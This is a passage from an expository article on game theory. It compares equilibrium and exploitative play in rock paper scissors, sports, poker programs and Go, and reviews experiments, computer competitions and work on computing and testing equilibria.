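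One possible explanation is that people want to play the equilibrium mix but are bad at randomizing. People who try to produce a random series usually switch too often. But *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis* (Shachat, 2002) elicited mixed strategies directly from people playing O'Neill's game, and the mixes they intended to play weren't minimax either.

Rock paper scissors shows the same contrast between averages and order. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students into groups of six, who played 300 rounds for money. A computer formed new pairs within each group every round. The prize for winning varied, and only 72 students played a version in which the two players' payoffs always had the same total. On average, those 72 chose rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each.

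After a win, students were much more likely to repeat their action than to change it. After a loss, they most often switched to the action that would have beaten their last opponent, except in the version with the smallest prize. Someone who lost with rock against paper, for example, tended to play scissors next. As a result, the groups drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors and back to rock. In the constant-sum version, one cycle took about 37 rounds on average.

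A player who knew about these habits could exploit them. If an opponent has just won with rock, paper is a good reply. If an opponent has just lost with rock, rock is a good reply, since scissors is the likely next move. The students had little chance to do this, because they usually faced someone new in the next round and didn't know how that person's last round had gone.

### How much the patterns are worth

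In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul (2020) had 58 fixed pairs of students play 300 rounds each. The winner in each pair finished 19.3 wins ahead on average. If everyone had played at random, the average gap would have been 11.3.

Luck sometimes adds to a real advantage and sometimes hides it, so subtracting one of these figures from the other doesn't give the real advantage. If luck and skill both follow a bell curve, an average advantage of about 16 wins per 300 rounds would explain the result. That is roughly 0.05 per round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

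The better players didn't win in streaks, which suggests that they exploited an opponent's lasting habits rather than short-lived patterns. They also missed much of what they could have exploited. Brockbank and Vul calculated how many net wins a perfect exploiter could have gained from various regularities in the students' moves. Exploiting even the simplest, a preference for one action over the others, would have gained more than the average winner's lead. Exploiting any one of eight more complicated patterns would have gained about 40 to 90 net wins per match.

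These estimates are too high, because they use the same moves both to find a pattern and to measure the gain from exploiting it. The most detailed patterns divide the 300 rounds into nine situations of about 33 rounds each. Anyone who picks the best reply to each situation after seeing the moves will seem to gain more than 40 net wins, even against a player who chose at random.

A fairer test is whether a program can predict moves before it sees them. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) had 192 students play 300 rounds each against one of eight such programs. Each program kept a running count of one type of pattern, predicted the student's most likely move and played the move that would beat it. The students didn't know they were playing a program.

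The programs' average results ranged from about 50 net wins to about 50 net losses. The three programs that tracked the most complicated patterns all won. One of them predicted each move from the student's previous two moves and beat 16 of its 20 opponents. At best, then, a program could average about 0.17 net wins per round against a typical student.

But the two simplest programs lost. One tracked how students moved relative to their own last action, and 17 of its 21 opponents finished ahead of it. The other tracked how students moved relative to the program's last action, and it lost to 22 of 26. Trying to exploit the students had made both programs predictable. They did worse than an equilibrium player, which would have broken even on average against the same students.

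*Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) examined how the students did this. Against the program that tracked responses to its own last action, students tended to make their moves in a more regular sequence, such as rock, paper, scissors, rock. In simulations, a player who always followed one such sequence gained about 0.2 a round in 36% of matches and broke even in most of the rest, but lost every round in about 10%. The students probably did well by changing the sequence when it stopped working.

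The students in all of Brockbank and Vul's experiments received course credit instead of money, so they may have tried less hard than people playing for money. The scoring gave 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so the game was zero-sum in net wins but not in points.

### Professional athletes

Athletes have much more experience than students and much more to gain. But nobody knows the exact payoff matrix of a tennis serve, so researchers can't compare a player's choices directly with the equilibrium mix. They usually test whether each action succeeds equally often and whether successive choices are independent.

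The test compares success rates because a player who wins more often with one action should use it more, until the opponent adjusts and the advantage disappears. If a server wins more points by serving to the left than to the right, the server isn't serving left often enough, and the receiver isn't guarding the left well enough.

Equal success rates do not show that the server is unpredictable. In the running game, T and B earn the same whenever the column player picks L 40% of the time regardless of the row player's pattern. This is true even if the row player alternates between T and B. Likewise, a server could alternate between left and right and still win equally often with both if the receiver didn't notice. Detecting this mistake requires testing the order of the serves.

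Mark Walker and John Wooders ran both tests in 2001 on ten professional tennis matches. They divided each match into four parts by who was serving and from which side of the court, giving 40 comparisons. The server's success rates differed significantly between serves to the left and serves to the right in only one of the 40, and chance alone would produce about two. But the servers changed direction more often than they would have if they had chosen at random, so a receiver could have predicted their serves slightly better than chance.

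With so few points per comparison, the first test could easily miss a mistake worth exploiting. Suppose a server wins about 65% of points and sends 75 serves to each side. Luck alone typically makes the two success rates differ by about 8 percentage points. If the true success rates differed by 10 percentage points, a standard significance test would miss the difference about three times in four.

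Gauriot, Page and Wooders used a much larger sample in *Nash at Wimbledon*, with nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. The men's success rates still fitted equilibrium closely, so the earlier result for men is unlikely to have been just due to too little data. The women's fitted less well, especially on first serves. The test includes a random step, so it produces a range of p-values instead of a single one. For the women's first serves, 44.9% of that range lay below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a theory, compared with 16.0% for their second serves. Even so, the women came far closer to equilibrium than O'Neill's students did.

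Penalty kicks in soccer are even closer to a textbook game, because the ball travels so fast that the kicker and goalkeeper must choose at nearly the same time. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) studied 1,417 kicks. Most kickers find it easier to shoot to one side, called their natural side. The table shows how often they scored.

| | Goalkeeper dives to the other side | Goalkeeper dives to the natural side |
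|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the other side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to the natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

In the equilibrium of this game, the kicker shoots to the other side 38.5% of the time, the goalkeeper dives there 42.0% of the time, and the kicker scores 79.6% of the time. In the actual kicks, kickers shot there 40.0% of the time and goalkeepers dived there 42.3% of the time. Kickers succeeded about equally often with either choice, as did goalkeepers, and Palacios-Huerta found no dependence between one choice and the next.

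The kickers chose the other side slightly too often. A goalkeeper who knew this and always dived there would have reduced the scoring rate from 79.6% to 79.1%, if the kickers didn't adjust. That is one goal in every 200 kicks, and most goalkeepers face far fewer penalties than that in their careers. An individual kicker may have a larger bias than the average, but goalkeepers see few penalties from any one kicker.

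In 2009, Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt found more mistakes in two sports with far more data. They analyzed over three million pitches in Major League Baseball and 125,000 choices between running and passing in the National Football League. Pitchers seemed to throw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too little. Both also switched between their options too often.

Kovash and Levitt estimated that correcting these mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games in a 162-game season and a football team more than half a game in a 16-game season. Those gains are small but valuable to a professional team. The estimates are rough. For example, a fastball can affect how a batter handles the next pitch, so comparing the results of single pitches leaves out some of what a pitcher is trying to do.

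These figures show what teams could gain by improving their own choices against the opponents they already face, but not directly how much an opponent could gain by predicting those choices. To gain from predicting pitches, a batter would need to know when a fastball was unusually likely and react in time.

### How large a bias people notice

A mistake doesn't lower a player's payoff unless the opponent exploits it. *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2003) tested how well people exploit an opponent who is biased but never adapts. In its game, each player chooses Left or Right. The column player pays the row player one token if both choose Left, two if both choose Right, and nothing if they choose differently. In equilibrium, each player chooses Left two-thirds of the time, and the row player earns an average of two-thirds of a token per round.

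The 102 students, half in each role, played 200 rounds for tokens worth 10 cents each. Each student faced a program that chose Left with a fixed probability, which ranged from 19% to 91% across students. The students knew that their opponent would stay the same, but not that it was a program. They could always see the full history of play.

Most students exploited the program once its bias exceeded about 15 percentage points. Most didn't earn significantly more than the equilibrium payoff when the program chose Left between 50% and 80% of the time, but they usually did outside that range. In the last 100 rounds, 35 of the 51 row players and 34 of the 51 column players had moved clearly toward the best response.

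The main exception was among column players facing a program that chose Left too rarely. Some failed to profit even when it chose Left only about 30% of the time, while others earned nearly as much as possible. Column players could gain only 0.01 tokens a round for each percentage point by which the program chose Left too rarely, compared with 0.02 for each point by which it chose Left too often.

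A bias of 15 points was also worth little. A student could gain 0.15 or 0.3 tokens per round from it, depending on its direction, which came to $3 to $6 over the whole session. Students who ignored smaller biases gave up less.

Programs that follow a sequence are harder to exploit than ones that favor one action. In another experiment, Brockbank had 217 students play 300 rounds of rock paper scissors against programs with fixed rules. Each program followed its rule 90% of the time, so a student who fully worked out the rule could win 90% of rounds, compared with a third for random play.

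| What the program's next move depended on | Number of programs | Students' average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last move, or the student's | 4 | 59.1% to 66.5% |
| Its own last move and whether it won, lost or tied | 2 | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| Its own last two moves and the last result | 1 | 34.1% |

Students quickly learned to exploit the whole rule against the first group. They began to do better than chance against the second group only in the last 100 rounds, and then mainly after ties, and they never did better than chance against the last program. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) calls the scope of people's adaptation "surprisingly limited".

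The second group included a program that repeated its move after a win and changed it after a loss, much like the students in Wang and colleagues' experiment. People therefore often fail to exploit a habit they share. This helps to explain why such habits last, since a person who plays mostly against other people rarely loses enough because of a habit to learn to stop.

### When a detectable bias is worth exploiting

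With enough data, a researcher can detect a bias that is too small for any player to use. Suppose an opponent chooses rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each, like the average student in the constant-sum version of Wang and colleagues' experiment. Always playing paper would earn 0.04 a round on average. The expected profit would reach twice the typical swing from luck only after about 1,700 rounds, so the player could easily lose money over a match of ordinary length.

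Some people are much easier to exploit than average. One of the 72 students chose rock 60% of the time. If that student split the remaining choices evenly between paper and scissors, always playing paper would earn 0.4 a round, and the expected profit would reach twice the typical swing from luck after 16 rounds. A player could therefore start with the equilibrium strategy, switch only when the evidence of a bias was very strong, and still collect most of the profit from opponents like this one.

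Against more typical students, an equilibrium player seems to give up about 0.05 a round compared with the better human players, judging by the real advantage in Brockbank and Vul's pairs. The equilibrium player seems to give up 0.17 a round compared with a good exploiter who knows what kind of pattern to look for, judging by the results of the most successful adaptive program. A player who looks for the wrong kind of pattern may lose as much as they would gain by looking for the right kind.

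Like rock paper scissors, O'Neill's game and the game with Left and Right have no gifts, so an equilibrium player collects none of the available profit. Poker opponents give gifts, so the profit an equilibrium player misses in these simple games is a poor estimate of what it would miss in poker.

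## Whether programs that exploit opponents outscore programs that play the equilibrium

Programs can play each other for millions of rounds, so their scores give a more reliable comparison than experiments with people. Programs that exploit opponents tend to finish ahead when a tournament adds up winnings against all players, including weak ones. Equilibrium play does better when the weak players drop out, or when opponents have time to study the programs they face.

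### The rock paper scissors competitions

*RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) invited programmers to enter programs that play rock paper scissors, also called RoShamBo. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. A program could see the whole record of the current match, but it didn't know who its opponent was and kept no memory of earlier matches.

The rules barred uniform random play, the equilibrium strategy. Billings told entrants they shouldn't want to use it anyway, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He had announced that the field would include some deliberately weak programs, so a program that drew every match could not win. He called random play "optimal" and distinguished it from "maximal" play, which takes risks to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

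One of the two divisions ranked programs by their total margin over all matches. The other repeatedly removed the lowest finishers until only the strongest programs were playing each other. Random play would have done much better in this second division than in the first. Its expected score against every opponent is zero, and all the scores in a round-robin add up to zero, so unless every program is tied, some other program scores below zero and goes out first. Apart from luck, a random player would therefore reach the last two and tie with the other finalist.

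Some people doubted that the contest would measure skill. Randolph Jones argued that any program able to exploit some opponents must be predictable to others, so the winner would be whichever program happened to suit the field. Billings replied that a strong program would beat a large field of weaker ones, and that the exact mix of opponents would matter little.

The results of the first competition supported Billings. According to a results report quoted by Boing Boing (2002), Dan Egnor's program, Iocaine Powder, won all 25 tournaments of the open competition and finished first in all six sets of 25 tournaments in a further "Best of the Best" competition.

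Iocaine Powder makes several predictions of the opponent's next move, for example from the opponent's most common action or from what followed similar stretches of play earlier in the match. It then allows for how far ahead the opponent is thinking. If the prediction is rock, the program can reply with paper. An opponent who expects paper will play scissors, so the program can play rock instead. If the opponent expects that too, they will play paper, and the program can play scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so each prediction gives only three possible replies. The program gets three more by assuming that the opponent is using the same method to predict the program's moves. It tracks how well each of these strategies would have done so far and plays the most successful one. Random play is among the candidates, so the program can switch to it when an opponent outguesses the other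 strategies.

Jason Hutchens's entry, MegaHAL, used a prediction method from a data compression program. Hutchens said that it drew fewer than five random numbers per 100 moves on average in tests against the sample opponents. That made it predictable, but a predictable program loses only to opponents who can work out its pattern. MegaHAL came third, according to the International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo*.

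One program, an unofficial entry by Tim Dierks, won every round against the random player by working out the state of the computer's random number generator.

A later website, RPSContest, ranked programs by the share of matches they won, regardless of the margin. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, random programs won about half their matches and tended to rank near the middle, while the top programs won 80% to 90%.

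### Measuring return and exploitability separately

A program can score well in a tournament and still have a serious weakness that few other entrants exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores programs in two ways, using a fixed population of 43 programs, mostly from Billings's first competition and some deliberately weak.

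A program's *population return* is its average net wins in a 1,000-round match against a randomly chosen member of the population. Its exploitability takes too much computation to calculate exactly, because the best opponent has to anticipate how the program will react to every possible sequence of moves. Lanctot and colleagues instead use the program's worst average result against any of the 43 members of the population. They also trained learning programs to exploit each member, and found that the simpler measure was about three-quarters of what the trained programs could win. The last column of the table subtracts the worst loss from the return.

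| Program | Population return | Worst average loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Low-regret learner with simple rules to choose from | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Regret matching over the three actions | 48 | 27 | 21 |
| Uniform random play | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| RussRocker4 | 172 | 530 | −357 |
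| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

Random play ranks 27th of the 43 on return and 17th on the combined score. RussRocker4, which came fourth in the 1999 competition, ranks 8th on return but 29th on the combined score, because one member of the population beats it by 530 a match. A tournament that only added up winnings would hardly show this weakness, since one bad match among 43 has little effect on the total.

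Greenberg, which won Billings's second competition in 2000, earns the most and also loses almost nothing to its worst opponent. So a program can exploit weak opponents heavily without losing much to the other programs in the field. Greenberg may still be far from equilibrium, because the measure covers only existing opponents, and a program built to beat Greenberg might win far more than 4.

The low-regret learners' returns depend heavily on what their regret is measured against. Regret matching nearly matches the best single action, which earns little here because most of the 43 programs don't strongly favor one action. Lanctot and colleagues then gave the learners six simple rules to choose from, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. This more than tripled the return, from 48 to 158 for regret matching, and slightly reduced the worst loss. Giving a learner separate regrets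 for every combination of recent moves raised the return a little further but made the learner much easier to exploit.

PopRL learned by playing the 43 programs and, sometimes, a copy of itself that searched for its weaknesses. This resembles a restricted Nash response. PopRL's score overstates how well it would do against unfamiliar programs, because it was tested on the same programs it trained against. In a related experiment, a learning program earned about 220 a match against the programs it had trained on. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 of the 43 programs and tested it on the other ten, it earned only 120 to 130, which is still far more than the equilibrium strategy's zero.

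### Two ways to score a poker competition

Poker opponents can make mistakes that benefit an equilibrium player, so equilibrium play has a better chance of winning a tournament in poker than in rock paper scissors. But early equilibrium programs only roughly approximated the equilibrium. At the 2003 Computer Olympiad, Vexbot won the gold medal in poker and Sparbot won the silver, according to ICGA's *Results Computer Olympiad*. Both programs came from the University of Alberta, but Vexbot adapted to its opponents, while Sparbot played an approximate equilibrium.

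The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006. To reduce the effect of luck, programs played each set of cards twice, swapping seats the second time. They could learn during a match but couldn't keep any memory of it for the next one. For several years the competition awarded prizes under two rules, much like Billings's two divisions. Under *total bankroll*, the program with the highest winnings against the whole field won. Under *instant run-off*, the organizers removed the program with the lowest winnings, recalculated the scores from the matches between the remaining programs, and repeated this until one was left.

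Suppose three programs enter a competition. The equilibrium program wins 1 chip a hand from the exploiter and 10 from a weak program, while the exploiter wins 40 from the weak program. The totals are 11 for the equilibrium program, 39 for the exploiter and −50 for the weak program, so the exploiter wins on total bankroll. Under instant run-off, the weak program is eliminated first because it has the lowest total. The equilibrium program then wins because only its match against the exploiter counts.

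An exact equilibrium program that plays both seats equally often doesn't lose to any opponent on average. By the same argument as for random play in rock paper scissors, its expected result can't be the worst in any round of an elimination. It has no such protection when programs are ranked by total bankroll, where the result depends on how many weak programs enter. If more copies of the equilibrium program joined the example above, each would win 1 chip a hand from the exploiter and break even with the others, but the exploiter would still lead until there were 29 of them.

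The two rules produced different winners. In the 2010 event for two-player limit hold'em, PULPO won on total bankroll and Rockhopper won the run-off. The University of Alberta team entered a different program under each rule. Nolan Bard and colleagues, from the same university, later built a program that chose among several precomputed counter-strategies during a match. They reported in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (2013) that this program would have won the 2011 limit event scored on total bankroll.

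### Libratus and DeepStack

The best-known successes of equilibrium play came against people. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta, and Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. Neither program modeled individual opponents.

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. It won an average of 0.49 big blinds a hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. This was a very large margin, given that a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. DeepStack beat all 11 of the professionals who finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, ten by a statistically significant margin.

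Libratus had a harder test in January 2017, when four specialists in this form of poker played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days. They split $200,000 in prize money according to how well they did. Each evening they studied the day's hands and discussed what they had found. Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand.

Libratus's basic strategy covered only some of the possible bet sizes, and each night it computed responses to other sizes that the professionals had been using often. This made Libratus harder to exploit, but it did not involve predicting how any of the professionals would play.

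If both sides had played equilibrium strategies, the average result would have been zero. The professionals therefore lost money mainly through mistakes that an approximate equilibrium program profits from automatically. But the matches don't show that equilibrium play was the most profitable choice, because no exploiting program played the same people. Such a program might have won more than 0.147 a hand, or might have lost its advantage once four experts studied it each evening.

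In 2019 Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee no longer applies. AlphaHoldem (2022) learned to play two-player poker well by playing against earlier versions of itself, using much less computation than DeepStack. Like earlier equilibrium-based programs, both treat each hand as a separate game and ignore what their opponents did in previous hands.

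### AlphaExploitem

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) adds a memory of earlier hands to AlphaHoldem's design. One part of the network processes the cards and another processes the betting in the current hand. The new part, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), summarizes each completed hand against the current opponent, then combines these summaries into a description of how the opponent plays.

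The program learned by trial and error against its strongest earlier versions, a broader selection of earlier versions, and a set of weak players written by hand. The weak players included one that nearly always raises, one that always calls and one that nearly always folds. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the program against these players and against others it had never played.

The table shows average winnings in big blinds a hand. The best-response column averages the most that anyone could win from each opponent. (The paper gives some of these figures in chips but plots them on the same scale.)

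| Game and opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem without its memory | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc hold'em, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc hold'em, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

In Leduc poker, the equilibrium strategy won a little over a quarter of the available profit without adapting, while AlphaExploitem won 60% to 72%. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from AlphaExploitem, its winnings fell by about half in Leduc and by more in Kuhn poker. Most of its advantage over the equilibrium strategy therefore came from adapting to the opponent during play.

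Against an equilibrium opponent, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even in Leduc. Murgoci and colleagues treat this as evidence that exploitation didn't weaken the program's basic play. But this is weak evidence about safety, because even always playing T in the running game earns the full 0.2 against an equilibrium opponent. The paper doesn't report AlphaExploitem's exploitability, so how much safety it gave up for its extra winnings is unknown.

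### StratFormer

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tests a program of the same name in Leduc hold'em. The program also uses a transformer. At each decision, it receives running totals of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations, such as when facing a raise.

Caen and colleagues trained it in two phases. It first played the equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponents' actions. It then learned to imitate a best response to each training opponent, with some pull back toward equilibrium. This pull was strongest against opponents near equilibrium and disappeared once an opponent's exploitability reached 0.4 big blinds a hand.

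In the test, StratFormer and an equilibrium program played the same deals against 12 new opponents, which covered six styles of play, each in a mild and a strong version. StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium program, but 0.821 more against the strong "maniac", which raises far too often. Without that opponent, the average advantage drops to 0.04.

StratFormer's advantage over equilibrium play depended heavily on how exploitable its opponents were. It averaged 0.22 more a hand than equilibrium play against the six most exploitable opponents, but 0.01 less against the six least exploitable. Its largest loss relative to equilibrium play, 0.171 a hand, came against a player who calls slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against this player, who rarely folds.

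The way they built these opponents also put the equilibrium program at a disadvantage. They started from the equilibrium strategy and changed its probabilities only where it mixes between actions, so the opponents used the same actions as the equilibrium strategy but in the wrong proportions, like the column player who picks L 60% of the time. An equilibrium player should only break even against such mistakes, because they are not gifts. The equilibrium program's measured results, from −0.05 to +0.04 a hand, fit this. Murgoci and colleagues' opponents made cruder mistakes, such as folding good hands, and the equilibrium strategy won a good deal from them.

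Against an equilibrium opponent, StratFormer earned 0.05 less per hand than the equilibrium program did. Caen and colleagues call this near-equilibrium safety, but their test has the same limitation as the AlphaExploitem test. They measured the exploitability of every test opponent but didn't report StratFormer's.

Neither program has faced human players or been tested in full-size poker. Leduc has only six cards, so researchers can calculate exact best responses for training or for judging the results. Nearly all the test opponents also played one fixed strategy throughout. The main exception was a Kuhn player who switched between two styles every 50 hands, regardless of how AlphaExploitem played. The tests therefore show that a program can learn to recognize and exploit fixed weaknesses, but not how it performs against an opponent that adapts to its play. Programs that check their exploitability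 before each hand, such as Li and Huang's, have done well against such opponents, though with much smaller gains.

### Language models

Lanctot and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022, without any training on rock paper scissors. They gave the model a short description of the task and the moves so far, and used it to predict the opponent's most likely next move. A simple program then played the move that beats the predicted one.

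| Model size (parameters) | Population return | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 110 | 323 |
| 1 billion | 177 | 175 |
| 7 billion | 199 | 165 |
| 70 billion | 201 | 46 |

The largest model earned only slightly more than the model with 7 billion parameters, but it was much harder to beat. Greenberg won 306 a match from the smallest model and 40 from the largest.

Even the largest model's return depended on a few very weak opponents. Six of the 43 programs, including one that always plays rock and one that cycles through the three moves in order, lost nearly every round to it and supplied two-thirds of its net winnings. Without them, its average falls from 201 to 79. Against the ten programs with the best combined scores, it averaged −8, slightly worse than the 0 expected from random play.

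The language model therefore exploited its opponents instead of playing the equilibrium. The strongest programs exploited it too, but only slightly. Its true exploitability is far higher than 46. The method always plays the reply to the model's top prediction and never randomizes, so an opponent with a copy of the model could win all 1,000 rounds.

Newer models can also learn to exploit an opponent, as those of Garcia Segura and colleagues did in matching pennies. Language models have done less well in poker. Murgoci and colleagues, citing a 2026 benchmark from the poker-training company GTO Wizard, report that these models struggle to match specialized programs, especially against equilibrium play. An equilibrium opponent profits only from outright errors, not from actions mixed in the wrong proportions, so a model that loses to one must be making such errors. But this kind of test doesn't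 show how well the model would exploit a weaker player. The benchmark also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### When opponents can study the winner

Resetting every program's memory between matches protects exploiters because no program can use one match to prepare for the next, but programmers can still learn from one competition to the next. Egnor published Iocaine Powder's code after it won in 1999. Entrants in the second competition could test their programs against the winners of the first, and most built on Iocaine Powder's methods (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019, *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*).

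Iocaine Powder came third in that second competition. The winner, Greenberg, used the same approach with more predictors and better methods of matching past sequences. Iocaine Powder had dominated the first competition too thoroughly for its success to have been luck, although Jones had suggested it might be. But its lead lasted only until other programmers could study it. Random play would have averaged zero in both years.

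## Whether the equilibrium strategy can be found, and which one to play

Anyone can work out the equilibrium strategy for rock paper scissors. In larger games a computer has to find one, and nobody has found one for full-scale poker or Go. Some games also have several equilibrium strategies, and these can earn different amounts when the opponent makes a mistake.

### Solving a payoff matrix

If a game is small enough to write out as a payoff matrix, a computer can find an equilibrium by solving the two linear programs behind the minimax theorem. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method can do this in weakly polynomial time. This means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which includes the digits of the payoffs. Payoffs with more digits can therefore require more arithmetic steps and make each step slower.

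In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning one whose number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Finding such an algorithm had been one of the two big open problems in optimization, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

In two-by-two games, the number of operations needed to find an equilibrium never depended on the length of the payoffs. If the payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and both players have to randomize, the row player's equilibrium probability of T is (d − c) / (a − b − c + d), or 2/5 in the running game. Computing it takes five arithmetic operations, whether the payoffs have one digit or a thousand. The new result shows that for matrices of any size, an exact equilibrium can be found in a number of operations that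 is at most a polynomial in the number of rows and columns, regardless of the length of the payoffs. This settles a theoretical question but makes little difference to most players, because their payoffs are short numbers that older methods already handled well.

The other open problem concerned the simplex method, which in its textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of feasible solutions. OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path between corners always exists. The textbook method therefore can't always be fast. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because working versions of the method don't follow the textbook and the smallest counterexample has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic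 zero-sum games with perfect information, in which chance affects play but nothing is hidden.

### Why poker is still too large

A payoff matrix needs a row for every complete plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A Texas hold'em player can be dealt any of 1,326 different pairs of cards. Even if the player's only decision were whether to call or fold, there would be 2¹³²⁶ plans, or about 10³⁹⁹.

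Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel found a way to avoid the matrix. Miltersen and Sørensen describe and extend this method in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*. The method uses one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities the player gives to those actions. The expected payoff is then linear in each player's variables, so linear programming still works. The call-or-fold decision needs only 2,652 of these variables, and the whole program grows in proportion to the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play.

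Researchers have used this method on simplified versions of two-player Texas hold'em with about ten million positions each. But the full no-limit game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so its linear program is too large to write down. A strongly polynomial algorithm doesn't help, because it only stops the number of steps from depending on how many digits the payoffs have, and the difficulty here comes from the size of the game tree.

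The limit version is much smaller. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a form of counterfactual regret minimization to compute a strategy within a thousandth of a big blind per hand of equilibrium. The program plays against itself and keeps its regret low at every decision, so that its average strategy approaches equilibrium.

The best no-limit poker programs first solve a simplified game, then work out parts of the real one in more detail as they come up. Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* that the simplification isn't guaranteed to be good. Even if a program started from an exact equilibrium, solving the end of a hand separately could produce a strategy that isn't part of any equilibrium of the full game.

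### Training an opponent to find the floor

In a small game like Leduc hold'em, a computer can find a strategy's worst-case average winnings by working out the opponent's best reply at every point in the game tree. For large games, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022) instead train an opponent. They freeze the program being tested and have a learning program play against it many times. The learner looks ahead by checking what the frozen program would do in each position. The learner's average winnings after training show how much an opponent can win against the frozen program.

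The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because the learner may not find the best reply. Suppose the frozen program always plays T in the running game. A learner that has so far learned to play R only 70% of the time holds the program to −0.1, which suggests an exploitability of 0.3, when the true figure is 1.2. So a trained opponent that wins proves that the program has a weakness, but the program may still have one if the opponent fails to win.

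Even a simple opponent can expose large weaknesses in a poker program. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2017) tested programs against an opponent that estimates which cards the program might hold, then chooses its action as if there would be no more betting. Several leading programs lost more to it than they would have lost by folding every hand. These programs played approximate equilibria of simplified games, but their worst-case results in the real game were very poor. The same kind of opponent failed to beat DeepStack, which is encouraging but doesn't establish DeepStack's worst-case result.

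### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go has no hidden information, so an equilibrium strategy for it doesn't need to randomize. Under scoring rules that prevent draws, a player who used such a strategy and took each color equally often would win at least half of their games against anyone. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human player but doesn't have this guarantee.

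In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's worst-case average score is at most −0.94, which makes it almost as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. An equilibrium strategy would guarantee an average score of at least 0 when players alternate colors.

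Ordinary amateurs can beat the trained opponent. In its most effective attack, it lets KataGo build a ring around a group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and loses all of it. The attack also works against other strong Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

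Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was a version of KataGo whose developers had added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. The second version went through repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and the third program used a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but new opponents trained to beat each program still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games, respectively. Most of their successful attacks were variations on the ring.

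A program's rating reflects its average results against the opponents it has met. Even a very high rating doesn't establish how the program would do against the worst opponent it could meet, because in self-play it mostly meets opponents with the same blind spots. KataGo's example isn't evidence against equilibrium play, since it wasn't playing an equilibrium strategy. But beating every opponent so far doesn't show that a program has the equilibrium guarantee.

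### Equilibrium strategies that earn different amounts

Even when a computer can find an exact equilibrium, it may not find the most profitable one. Suppose the row player in rock paper scissors has a fourth action, pebble, and the column player can fumble. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
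| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Pebble** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

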